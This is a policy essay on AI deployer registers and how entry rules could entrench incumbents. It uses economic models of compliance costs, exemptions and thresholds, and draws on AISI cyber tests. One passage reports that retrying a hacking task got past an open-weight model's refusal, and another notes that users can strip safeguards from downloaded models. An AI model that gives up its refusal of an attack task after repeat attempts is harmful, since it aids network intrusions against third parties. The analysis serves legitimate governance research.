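# Registering AI deployers: restricting risky capabilities without entrenching incumbents

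## What registering AI deployers means, and how it could protect incumbents

A register of AI deployers is a public authority's list of the organisations that run AI models or offer them to others. Several proposals would require anyone who runs a *capable model* to register, meaning a model whose tested abilities could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Some would also require these organisations to get permission first. The aim is to restrict only the *risky capability*, the particular ability that worries officials. A model that can attack a network can also translate letters and do accounts, and few people want to restrict those uses.

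An *incumbent* is a firm already established in a market when a rule takes effect. A rule about who may enter the market can help incumbents even if they dislike the paperwork, because the paperwork hurts newcomers more. *Entrenchment* is a lasting gain in incumbents' position that comes from the rule itself and not from better products or lower costs. Critics of AI licensing often predict entrenchment, which they call regulatory capture. They may be right, but that depends largely on the kind of rule and which firms it covers.

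### Developers and deployers

A *developer* trains a model. A *deployer*, also called an operator, runs a model, offers it to others, or uses it in its own work. One company can be both.

OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer. It trained GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and serves it to customers, so it can read the traffic, refuse a request or close an account.

A small security firm might sell network check-ups built on Astra. Its software would send each request to OpenAI through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program use another's. The firm would be only a deployer because it hasn't trained a model. OpenAI could still cut the firm off, but it may know little about the firm's customers.

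A third firm downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer of an open-weight model receives no data back, cannot ban a user and cannot recall the model. Users can remove its safeguards and pass on copies.

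Legal uses of the term "operator" differ, which causes some confusion. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses it broadly to include providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers. In the narrower sense, the operator is whoever runs the model.

### Why the operator matters

Much of the existing law focuses on developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new model, as FPF's *California's SB 53* explains. The case for covering operators too rests partly on a test that AISI published on 1 December 2026.

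AISI built Zero Energy, a simulation of the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier simulations of this kind, it had no weak route that the testers had planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

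The conditions matter as much as the price. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a full account of them:

- AISI tested the model without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users.
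- The models had no internet access and no login credentials. A setup error did give them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would begin.

So the test shows what Astra can do for someone who runs it without the safeguards, not that a member of the public can rent it and break into a real company. The result depends on the operator as much as on the model. OpenAI decides whether Astra's safeguards stay on, but when a model's weights can be downloaded, the deployer decides. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that a few repeat attempts got past the refusal.

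On AISI's cyber tests, the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, open models with Astra's skills would appear around the spring of 2027. This date is an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps closed models have made since April 2026.

Attackers already use the weaker ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported. The agency put the attackers' low costs down largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal API resellers. Someone running an open model is an operator, and so is a reseller, and a rule that binds only developers reaches neither. (It does not follow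 that either would sign a register. The same agency also said that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen.)

Another reason to look at operators is that training alone does not determine what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the abilities and risks of AI systems come increasingly from "scaffolding", the software and hardware around the model, and from the computing power that runs it. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they get more time to think. Two deployers can therefore build systems with quite different capabilities from the same model.

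Ball and Ramakrishnan instead want frontier law to cover the large firms that develop the strongest systems. They warn that rules aimed at uses deter adoption by raising costs for the users of models. This is a fair objection to a register of deployers, because the added costs could also deter new entrants. But their proposal would do little about the third firm above, where the operator is the only party left to regulate.

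### What it takes to restrict a capability

An authority needs more than a list of names if it wants security professionals to keep using AI to break into networks, with the owners' consent, and everyone else to stop.

The authority first needs to know who the operators are and have a real person or legal entity it can reach for each one. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares this to company registration, which requires a firm to name an agent to receive court papers. The authority then needs conditions on use. For example, a deployer might have to get the owner's written consent before attacking a network, check who its customers are and keep logs.

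Somebody also has to review those logs. Providers do some of this for their own customers. OpenAI, for example, monitors accounts it rates as higher risk more widely and refuses a broader range of their cyber requests. It also runs a form of *vetted access*, in which a provider opens restricted abilities only to users it has checked. No provider can do the same for a firm running downloaded weights, so the authority must rely on that firm's own records or on inspectors.

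Finally, the authority must be able to withdraw the registration, and withdrawal must have consequences for the firm. McKernon and colleagues propose a register of models, filed by their developers. They would fine offenders a percentage of turnover and require a model's users to check that it is registered. A register of deployers could borrow the second idea by requiring customers and cloud hosts to turn away any firm the authority has struck off. Even so, the firm would keep its downloaded copy of the model and could still run it, though unlawfully.

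### From notification to licence

Governments have several kinds of entry rule to choose from, and they differ mainly in what they let officials refuse.

| Rule | What the firm does | What the authority may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tells the authority that it is starting | Nothing |
| Registration | Files required information and keeps it current | A filing that is incomplete or false |
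| Certification | Shows that it, or its product, meets a published standard | A certificate, where the firm or product fails the standard |
| Licence | Asks for permission and waits for the answer | The activity itself, in whole or in part |

Certification blocks entry only if another rule makes the certificate compulsory. A licence can come with limits, and the authority may revoke it.

Many regimes combine these. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires suppliers to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and to get special authorisation for substances of high concern, so a few chemicals need something close to a licence while most need only a filing. The one-tonne line is a *threshold*, a level above which a duty applies.

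However, a statute can call a licensing scheme "registration". For example, a law might require every deployer of a capable model to "register" by filing a form that describes its security measures. The firm may not start until the agency accepts the form, and the agency may decline it if it finds the measures inadequate. This is effectively a licence, because officials can stop the firm before it starts, on a judgement it cannot fully predict.

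Whether a requirement is a registration or a licence usually depends on what happens if officials do nothing and on what counts as a ground for refusal. If officials do nothing, a firm may go ahead under registration but not under a licence. A clerk can see that an address is missing, but deciding that a security plan is inadequate takes discretion, which turns the filing into a licence. A rule that deems every filing accepted after, say, thirty days unless the agency objects falls in between, and the more often the agency objects, the closer the rule comes to a licence.

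McKernon and colleagues are aware of this. Their register would impose no licensing requirement or mandatory standards, and would collect only information, most of which developers already hold. But they would also forbid the use of unregistered models, so the scheme remains registration rather than licensing only as long as a complete filing automatically leads to an entry. If officials could withhold an entry, they could use the register to ban a model.

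The power to remove firms from the register raises a milder version of the problem. A register needs that power to restrict a capability, so it shares one feature with a licence, but it can still let firms join without prior approval.

### Four routes to entrenchment

The most familiar way registration could protect incumbents is through a *fixed compliance cost*, a cost of obeying the rule that does not grow with the firm's sales. If registering and keeping the required records costs $60,000 a year (an invented figure), a deployer with annual sales of $300 million spends 0.02 per cent of its sales on compliance, while one with sales of $600,000 spends 10 per cent.

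Legislators often grant firms below some size an *exemption* from all or part of the duty. Firms may then stay just under the threshold, which leads to *bunching*, an unusual number of firms right below it. Size is also a poor guide to danger here, because if a model without safeguards can compromise a test network for $168, a two-person firm can afford to run it.

Second, registration could protect incumbents by delaying newcomers. Incumbents can keep selling while a newcomer waits for an answer, especially if the law lets existing firms carry on while officials consider their applications. Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that open-source providers regularly match the leading models about six months later. A three-month wait could therefore use up half the head start of a start-up built around a newly released ability.

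Discretionary approval can protect incumbents less visibly. If nobody can tell in advance what makes an applicant acceptable, investors will hesitate to fund new firms. Officials also have reason to favor firms they already know, because they will be blamed if they approve a firm that later causes harm, while hardly anyone will notice if they reject a good one. Incumbents can also hire people who understand the agency, and can object to other firms' applications.

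Registration could also protect incumbents if the *gatekeeper*, whoever decides which firms or users get in, competes with the applicants. An authority short of technical staff may be tempted to let the big developers vet deployers on its behalf, but those developers also sell to end customers. The security firm in the earlier example might need approval from a company that has, or is planning, a competing security product. If the company refused, an outsider would struggle to tell whether its reasons were honest. A similar problem arises if a committee of established firms writes the certification standard.

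A rule is working as intended if a careless deployer closes because it cannot meet a sensible condition, so not every firm that closes because of a rule is a victim of entrenchment.

### Measuring concentration and finding its cause

*Market concentration* is the extent to which a market's sales go to a few firms. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

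If four deployers have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest leaves the market when a register opens and all its customers move to the largest, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the HHI rises to 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

The index has risen by 800 points, but that doesn't show why the small firm left. The index also depends on which companies the analyst counts as part of the market. Goldstein and Salib count three or four companies at the front of AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. If the analyst also includes followers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen, the market looks much less concentrated.

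AI could become concentrated even without a register. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while answering one more question costs very little. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI has the features of a natural monopoly.

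Goldstein and Salib reply that training the best model is expensive but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, and that user data, which once favoured the firms with the most customers, now matters less to progress. AISI's measured gap of four to seven months fits their first claim, at least for hacking skills. But Goldstein and Salib leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where concentration could still harm the firms that depend on them. Their argument also requires that firms behind the leaders can sell their models, so a register that made open-weight models expensive to run would weaken the competitors their argument relies on.

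A deployer that rents or downloads a model pays nothing for training, and it can rent chips by the hour. Its other fixed costs may be so small that compliance becomes the largest of them, so a rule that a developer would barely notice could keep a deployer from opening. Researchers can isolate this effect by comparing the market before and after the rule with a similar market that the rule did not cover, since a rise in chip prices would affect both markets but the rule would affect only one.

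AI offers few comparisons of that kind because its own registers and vetting schemes are still young. The evidence comes mostly from medicines and medical devices, financial services, export licensing, and telephones and routers, all of which differ from AI in important ways. Customs officers can stop a medicine or a router at a border, but a model can be copied across it over the internet. Medicines also need clinical trials that cost vastly more than a filing, so their history probably overstates how much a simple register would reduce market entry. Financial regulation is closer in form because it follows the firm continuously, but banks hold other people's money and one bank's failure can spread to others. Export licensing is closest in purpose because it tries to keep a capability from certain users, though it mostly controls the sale and not what the buyer does afterwards.

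## Economic models of registration costs, exemptions and entry

When a compliance cost drives a small deployer out of business, its customers move to the remaining firms, which become more profitable. A market can therefore lose some firms to a new rule and then stabilize, and economists use models to work out where it does. These models leave out a great deal, but they show which features of a rule are harmful and which are not.

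### A fixed cost in a market with free entry

In the standard textbook model, identical firms each choose how much to sell. The price falls as total sales Q rise, and equals a − bQ. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F to be in business.

Each firm picks the quantity that is best for it, given what the others sell. With n firms in the market, each ends up selling (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price exceeds c by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives a firm's earnings before its fixed cost, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New firms keep entering until those earnings only just cover F, which happens when

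n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

Suppose a − c is 100, b is 1 and F is 100. Then n is 100/10 − 1, so nine firms survive. A registration cost of 300 raises the fixed cost to 400, and n falls to 100/20 − 1, or four.

| | Before registration | After registration |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per firm | 100 | 400 |
| Number of firms | 9 | 4 |
| Sales per firm | 10 | 20 |
| Total sales | 90 | 80 |
| Price above unit cost | 10 | 20 |
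| HHI | 1,111 | 2,500 |

More than half the firms leave the market, but total sales fall by only a ninth because the four that remain each sell twice as much as before. Buyers pay more and buy less, which leaves them worse off by 850 in the model's units.

The surviving firms are larger but still only break even, because their extra earnings go on registration. So the model produces concentration without entrenchment. Entrenchment arises only if the rule treats old and new firms differently.

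Suppose the law excuses the nine existing firms and charges only newcomers the 300. Nothing changes at first, but then demand grows and a − c rises to 150. Without the rule, five more firms would enter and profits would stay at zero. With it, a tenth firm would earn about 186 before fixed costs of 400, so it stays out, and each of the nine makes a profit of 125. A tenth firm could not break even until a − c reached 220. A clause that lets existing deployers carry on under easier terms therefore deserves more suspicion than the size of the fee.

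Other assumptions also drive the result:

- The cost is fixed. If the same money were collected as a charge on each unit sold, large firms would have no advantage in paying it.
- The cost is large compared with what firms already pay. A filing that costs 10 instead of 300 would remove one firm of the nine, and only because all nine were just breaking even.
- The market is small. If a − c were 1,000, registration would cut the number of firms from 99 to 49 and the HHI would go from 101 to 204, which few competition authorities would notice.
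- Every firm sells the same thing. A deployer with a specialism that no one else offers can pass on more of the cost.

A higher fixed fee per firm also leads to fewer and larger firms when firms take the market price as given, as Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson (2011) found in *Tax policy and the missing middle*. In their model the fee can still be worth charging, because each firm costs the government money to administer and ought to bear that cost.

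### The arithmetic of a threshold

Exempting small firms, the obvious remedy, can make it more profitable for a firm to limit its sales than to register. Suppose registration costs $300,000 a year, applies only to deployers with sales above $10 million, and firms keep 10 cents of profit from each dollar of sales. A firm that would sell $11 million without the rule would make $1.1 million. Under the rule, it would make $800,000 if it registered and $1 million if it turned customers away to stay at $10 million.

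A firm gains from growing past the cut-off only if the extra sales bring in more than $300,000 in profit, which requires more than $3 million in extra sales. Any firm that would otherwise have sold between $10 million and $13 million therefore does better by staying at the cut-off.

The width of this dead zone is the compliance cost divided by the profit margin. The zone ends at $16 million with a 5 per cent margin and at $11 million with a 30 per cent margin. Deployers that mostly resell someone else's model on thin margins would be affected most.

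Under a gradual phase-in, the cost could start at zero and rise by 5 cents for each dollar of sales above $10 million, until it reached the full $300,000 at $16 million.

| Natural sales | Profit if it stays at $10m | Profit if it registers, full cost at once | Profit if it registers, phased in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11m | $1.00m | $0.80m | $1.05m |
| $12m | $1.00m | $0.90m | $1.10m |
| $13m | $1.00m | $1.00m | $1.15m |
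| $14m | $1.00m | $1.10m | $1.20m |
| $16m | $1.00m | $1.30m | $1.30m |

Now every firm in the table does better by growing, but the phase-in has to be long enough. If the cost were phased in between $10 million and $13 million, it would rise by 10 cents per extra dollar of sales and take the whole profit on each extra sale. Even the longer phase-in takes half of that profit, so a firm whose margins shrink as it expands may still stop growing early.

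An authority can easily scale a fee with a firm's sales, but a requirement to employ a security officer is harder to scale. The authority can instead phase in duties, for example by requiring a short filing at first and audited logs later.

Dharmapala and colleagues worked out the general version of this problem for taxes. Their government can see how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is, and it exempts firms below some output. Firms that would have been a little larger shrink to qualify. The most they lose by shrinking is what the tax would have cost them, and the firm for which the two are equal marks the upper edge of the gap. No firm produces an amount inside it. This is the "missing middle", an economy with small firms and large firms and nothing between. (The next section takes up how much bunching researchers have measured at real thresholds.)

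They conclude that the gap can be worth accepting. Processing a firm costs the government roughly the same whatever the firm's size, so exempting small firms can be worthwhile even though some will stay small on purpose. Their case for an exemption is strongest when an industry yields little revenue beyond the cost of collecting it. A very narrow exemption, used by only a handful of firms, is worse than none, because those firms lose about as much by shrinking as they save by being exempt.

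They also considered graduated schedules, in which lower taxes just above the cut-off keep more firms growing. A tax that rises smoothly from zero is wasteful, though, because the government would be processing firms that pay almost nothing. For a register, this suggests that the exemption should depend on what a filing is worth to the authority. Reading a one-page form costs little, so there is little reason to excuse anyone from sending it. Inspections cost more, so the case for exempting some firms from them is stronger.

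Their result is theoretical, and they present it as a possibility, not a description of any real economy. The firms in their model also cannot split up to get under the threshold, whereas a deployer could divide itself into two companies quite cheaply unless the law counted them together.

### When exempt firms do the harm

Exempting a small firm from a tax loses little revenue, but risk may not shrink with the size of the firm in the same way. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) models rules meant to prevent harm.

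In his model, every unit of output harms outsiders, and regulation reduces the harm per unit without eliminating it. Compliance costs each firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Firms differ in efficiency, which the regulator cannot observe, so the exemption has to depend on output. The most efficient firms produce a lot and comply, a middle group keeps output at the exemption threshold, and the least efficient firms produce below it, making as much as they would without the rule.

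Exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because nobody makes them take precautions and the exemption draws business towards them. Kaplow cites evidence that American production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this worsened air quality. Fines and lawsuits also work poorly against firms with few assets. That is normally an argument for regulating such firms in advance, yet legislators tend to exempt them.

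His most surprising finding is that higher compliance costs need not justify a wider exemption. In the threshold example, the firm that would have sold $13 million saves $300,000 in compliance costs by stopping at $10 million, but it also loses $300,000 of profit on the sales it gives up. These amounts cancel, so only the change in harm is left to weigh.

The firm's total harm can rise or fall, because the firm becomes less careful but also smaller. It now makes 10 units of sales without precautions instead of 13 with them. Staying small does more harm if registration would lower the harm per dollar of sales by more than about 23 per cent, and less harm if the reduction would be smaller.

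In Kaplow's model, the best policy can be to exempt no firms, however expensive the rule is. An exemption lets in inefficient firms that could not operate under the rule, and if unregulated output is harmful enough, each does society more harm than good. Their exit is then one of the benefits of regulation.

This fits AI deployers rather well, and arguably too mildly, since Kaplow's harm rises in step with output and a deployer's need not.

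But Kaplow sets competition policy aside. His model holds the market price fixed, so it omits the main cost in the free-entry model, the rise in price when firms are lost. His argument refutes the claim that high compliance costs are enough to justify an exemption, but not the claim that a market needs new entrants. Anyone who wants both safety and entry therefore has to weigh the two models against each other. One way to ease the conflict is to define the exemption by what a deployer's system can do, so that small firms are exempt only if their systems are harmless.

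### Who asks for the rule

The models so far take the rule as given. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, asked why governments adopt such rules and argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

Stigler argued that an industry with political influence usually asks for something other than cash, such as a limit on entry, because cash attracts new firms that share it, while a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed interstate truckers fell for decades while freight grew enormously, despite more than 5,000 applications a year.

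Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so big firms do not get everything they want. The oil import quotas of 1959 covered 11.4 per cent of the smallest refiners' daily needs but only 3.8 per cent of the largest refiners'. This influence helps explain why exemptions for small businesses are so common, whatever their economic merits. Stigler also noted that some trades, such as domestic service, are too hard to police for entry control to be worth seeking. The same may be true of running downloaded models in private.

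Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) formalises Stigler's argument and moderates its conclusion. Favours to an industry provoke opposition from the people who pay for them, and officials must spend political effort to reduce that opposition. Officials therefore give the industry less than it could take. The model predicts a compromise that limits both the size of the favoured group and its gains.

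The theory is easy to overuse. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought it the most promising account available but found significant weaknesses in its logic and the evidence for it. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman later accepted that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. This version is more useful for a register of deployers because it does not assume that anyone had bad motives.

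A firm can benefit from a rule that costs it money, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A large firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit.

Suppose many small deployers each sell 1,000 subscriptions a year and break even at a price of $100, while a large one sells 100,000 at the same price. If registration costs every firm $10,000 a year, the small firms need another $10 per subscription to break even, so the price rises towards $110. The large firm's cost rises by 10 cents per subscription. If it kept all its customers at $110, it would be almost $1 million a year better off.

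Raising competitors' costs is profitable immediately, unlike selling at a loss to ruin them, and it works even if the small firms stay in business. Stigler gives an example from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

The strategy fails if buyers have an alternative. A customer who can download an open-weight model and run it in-house will not pay $110 for long. However, a firm that uses a model in its own work is also a deployer, so a broad register would add a cost to that alternative too.

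Technical standards, like costs, can protect incumbents. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that the first firms in a new market are the first to gain political influence, and can lobby for standards that match their own approach. Later entrants then copy that approach to be safe, and other designs go unexplored. He adds that the choice between regulating the model and regulating the application will affect which parts of the industry gain political influence. The essay does not present a tested model, but it identifies a risk in detailed security standards for deployers that a simple filing would avoid.

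### When a standard enlarges the market

By contrast, Hayne Leland argued in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that a minimum standard can leave buyers better off when they cannot judge quality, even though it keeps some sellers out.

Suppose a careful security test is worth $100 to a client and costs $80 to provide, while a careless one is worth $40 and costs $30. Clients cannot tell them apart. If half the sellers are careless, a test is worth $70 on average, so clients will pay about that much, which is less than the $80 a careful test costs to provide. The careful sellers leave, and once clients notice, they will pay only $40 for the careless tests that remain. A standard that excludes careless sellers brings back careful tests.

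In the free-entry model, trust of this kind raises a, the most that buyers will pay. Suppose registration costs 300 as before, but lifts a − c from 100 to 120 because the service really is better. Five firms survive instead of nine, but total sales rise from 90 to 100 and buyers' surplus (what the service is worth to them, less what they pay) rises from 4,050 to 5,000. Buyers are better off even though the HHI rises from 1,111 to 2,000, so a rise in concentration is weak evidence of harm on its own. Trust would have to double a − c to 200 to keep all nine firms in the market, which is a lot to expect.

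Leland argued that a standard helps most where buyers care a great deal about quality and good quality is cheap to provide. He also expected that an industry writing its own standard would tend to set it too high.

Leland's gain applies to only some customers of AI deployers. A company that hires a firm to attack its own network has strong reason to want a careful one. But misuse mostly harms outsiders, so a customer who wants a hacking tool with no questions asked will not pay more for a seller that checks identities. The gain also depends on an authority that examines quality, because buyers learn nothing about quality from a register that accepts every complete filing.

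### What competition does to the regulator's information

An authority that wants to restrict risky capabilities has to find out which ones are risky, and firms often know more about this than it does. Callander and Li (2024) find in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that a competitive market makes it harder for the authority to learn from firms, even though it has more of them to ask.

In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. One incumbent dominates the existing market, and several entrants hope to win the new one. The firms know how good each product would be, while the regulator knows only the probabilities and dislikes products that fall below a safety threshold. The firm with the best product takes the whole market.

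An entrant earns nothing if the technology is banned, so it will recommend approval whenever it expects to win the market, however harmful its product. The regulator therefore learns nothing about safety from the entrant's recommendation. The incumbent has a profitable business to lose, so it recommends approval only if the new technology would make it better off. Its advice is credible, but it won't recommend good technologies that would give the market to a competitor.

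More competitors make that silence more likely. In the model, each firm is equally likely to have the best new product, so the incumbent has a one in two chance against one entrant and a one in ten chance against nine. If the regulator approves only on the incumbent's word, the chance of approval can be no higher than that. Adding firms improves the best new product but makes it less likely that anyone can use it.

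Once there are enough firms, the best product is so likely to be good that the result changes and the regulator approves by default. Competition then causes a different problem, because an entrant with a harmful product will support approval and the incumbent's warning no longer affects the decision.

Two of their remedies are awkward for anyone worried about entrenchment, because they use market concentration to obtain information. The regulator could protect the incumbent from competition for a limited time, so that the incumbent has something to gain from speaking up, or let it buy the firm with the best product. A third remedy is to open the existing market to competition, so that an entrant can win it and become credible too.

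Callander and Li's claim that AI fits their model is only partly convincing. The model excludes hard evidence and small-scale trials, so the regulator has only firms' recommendations. But regulators can use tests like AISI's to assess hacking ability without relying on firms' claims. The model fits better where tests are weak, such as in predicting how widely criminals will use a capability once many deployers offer it. It also concerns the approval of a whole technology rather than the admission of particular firms. Its lesson for a register is to fund independent testing, since otherwise the officials who choose which capabilities to restrict will have good reason to listen mainly to incumbents.

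### Models of the AI supply chain

Several recent papers use economic models to analyze how an AI model provider, its business customers and a regulator affect one another. Each covers some of the effects a rule on deployers would have.

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study one provider that serves two competing firms. Each firm fine-tunes the provider's model (trains it further on the firm's own data) and sells the result. Policies that increase price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, lower prices leave the firms too little reason to improve their products. Policies that increase quality competition always help consumers, but they lower the firms' profits and raise the provider's.

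A register that required deployers to publish accurate information about their systems would resemble the second kind of policy. The model suggests that consumers would benefit and that the provider would collect some of the gain. It assumes there are always two deployers, so it cannot show how many would survive. If the policy reduces deployers' profits and registration adds a fixed cost, the free-entry model suggests that some would leave, and consumers might then not benefit.

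In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), the vendor decides how open its system is to inspection and how much it does to prevent harm. The deployer can monitor the system, but monitoring is of little use if switching vendors is so expensive that the deployer can't credibly threaten to do it. In that case, the vendor meets the paperwork requirement exactly and does too little to prevent harm.

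In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits it is 37 per cent, and with lower switching costs it is 27 per cent. Adding independent audits to lower switching costs reduces it to zero. The numbers are illustrations and not estimates, but their order matters. Requiring documents from deployers may produce documents without reducing harm, because the vendor is the party able to reduce it. This is a reason to give registered deployers audit rights and an easy way to change vendors. The argument does not apply to deployers running downloaded weights, who control the safeguards themselves. The model also does not include market entry.

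*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a licence with an entry fee can keep out providers that break the rules and keep in those that obey. The licence ties what a provider may earn to its test results. A provider that expects to fail the tests does not expect to recover the fee, so it does not apply. In this setting a fixed cost is useful because it deters rule-breakers, an effect that the free-entry model could not capture.

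The scheme fails if two unacceptable systems can be combined into one that looks acceptable. Suppose a deployer must average at least 70 on each of two tests. One of its models scores 60 and 100, and the other scores 100 and 60, so both fail. If the deployer sends half of its traffic to each, it averages 80 on both tests and passes. Checklists with several tests are vulnerable to this, and a regulator who tightens them enough to prevent it will exclude some honest providers. The paper considers one provider at a time and ignores differences in size, so it leaves out honest small deployers whose sales could never cover the fee.

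In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) favour two-stage approval. The regulator either allows release at once or first requires a trial with a limited number of users and uses the results to decide on wider release. They show that this can beat a tax on harm when developers are privately more optimistic than the regulator about the risks. A register could similarly let new deployers start small while they build a record.

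But their market has a single developer, and their main analysis assumes that trials have no fixed cost. They note that with such a cost, some systems would be neither tested nor released. This is the same entry problem, and it would most affect firms with little to sell. The second stage also requires that the system can be withdrawn, so it would not work for open-weight models.

None of the four models lets the number of deployers change, so a register's effect on the provider has to be worked out from the earlier arithmetic. Suppose deployers pay the provider 20 in model fees for each unit they sell. If registration cuts their number from nine to four and the provider keeps its price the same, total sales fall from 90 to 80 and the provider's revenue falls from 1,800 to 1,600. A provider that only rents out its model should therefore oppose a costly register of deployers. One that also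 sells to end customers could recover the lost 200, and perhaps more, by selling to customers of the five firms that closed.

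## Compliance cost by firm size, and what firms do near a threshold

In American payroll data, the smallest firms spend the smallest share of their wages on complying with government rules, firms with about 500 employees spend the largest, and the biggest firms come in between. In the free-entry model, by contrast, every firm pays the same fixed cost, so the cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large firm's.

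### Compliance work as a share of wages

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured compliance costs from the tasks workers do. They searched O*NET, a US government database of 19,636 tasks across occupations, for words such as "regulation". After removing false matches by hand, such as a programmer's "codes", they kept 829 tasks and used them to estimate the share of each occupation's time spent on regulation. Compliance officers had the highest share, at 34 per cent.

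They then used a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces, which records employment and wages by occupation at each one. Combining the two gives the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory work. Between 2002 and 2014 this share averaged 1.34 per cent, or 3.33 per cent on a broader definition that includes tax compliance.

The measure changes as expected when regulation changes. It rose at credit card issuers after a 2009 law restricted their fees. In oil and gas, it fell after a 2005 law relaxed environmental rules and rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill led to new ones.

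The share of the wage bill spent on compliance peaks in firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47 per cent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than in the largest. The share is therefore about a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest. At the sample's average wage of roughly $43,700, a 500-person firm spends about $365,000 a year on regulatory work and a two-person firm about $1,000.

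The fall beyond 500 employees seems to come from fixed costs. Large firms hire specialists and concentrate compliance work among them. The specialists' share of compliance spending almost triples from firms of 50 people to firms of 5,000.

The rise up to 500 employees has two plausible causes: the law may exempt small firms, or small firms may ignore rules because inspectors rarely visit. Trebbi and colleagues tested these using records from twelve federal agencies on the hours of paperwork each agency expected its new rules to cause and the number of staff it employed on regulation. They sorted tasks by whether firms' spending on them tracked the paperwork hours or the staffing. Firms of about 500 people spend 0.57 percentage points more of their wage bill on compliance than the smallest firms, and tasks that track paperwork hours account for 0.55 of those points. Spending on tasks that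 track staffing is about the same share of the wage bill at every size. This suggests that exemptions explain most of the rise. The sorting is rough, since they could not classify 35 per cent of the tasks and split those evenly between the two groups, but the difference is large enough that even considerable sorting errors would not eliminate it.

Small firms bear a light burden mainly because the law requires less of them, so the low figure doesn't show that they cope well with regulation. A register of deployers with no exemption for small firms would depart from the usual American pattern. At the invented cost of $60,000 a year, a two-person firm would pay about sixty times what such a firm now spends in staff time on all government rules together.

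The method also misses some costs that matter most to small firms, such as fees to outside lawyers and accountants. Industry surveys put these fees at only 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing, but the share is probably higher for a firm with no compliance staff. The method may also miss the time an owner spends filling in forms at the weekend. Trebbi and colleagues used 14 million job advertisements to check whether people with the same job title do more regulatory work in small firms, and found that mid-sized firms asked for compliance skills most often. But job advertisements would not show the work of owners who fill in the forms themselves.

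Comparisons of compliance cost by firm size also depend on whether costs are measured per employee or as a share of turnover. A 1995 study by Thomas Hopkins measured paperwork and tax costs against turnover and found that the smallest firms paid about twice the share that the largest paid. An AI deployer with ten employees and $20 million in sales would look tiny by headcount but substantial by turnover.

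### Inferring a cost from banks that stay small

Wage data measure the total cost of all rules, and it is hard to separate out the cost of any one. Researchers can estimate the cost of a single rule from how firms behave near its threshold, because those firms have to decide whether avoiding the rule is worth the trouble.

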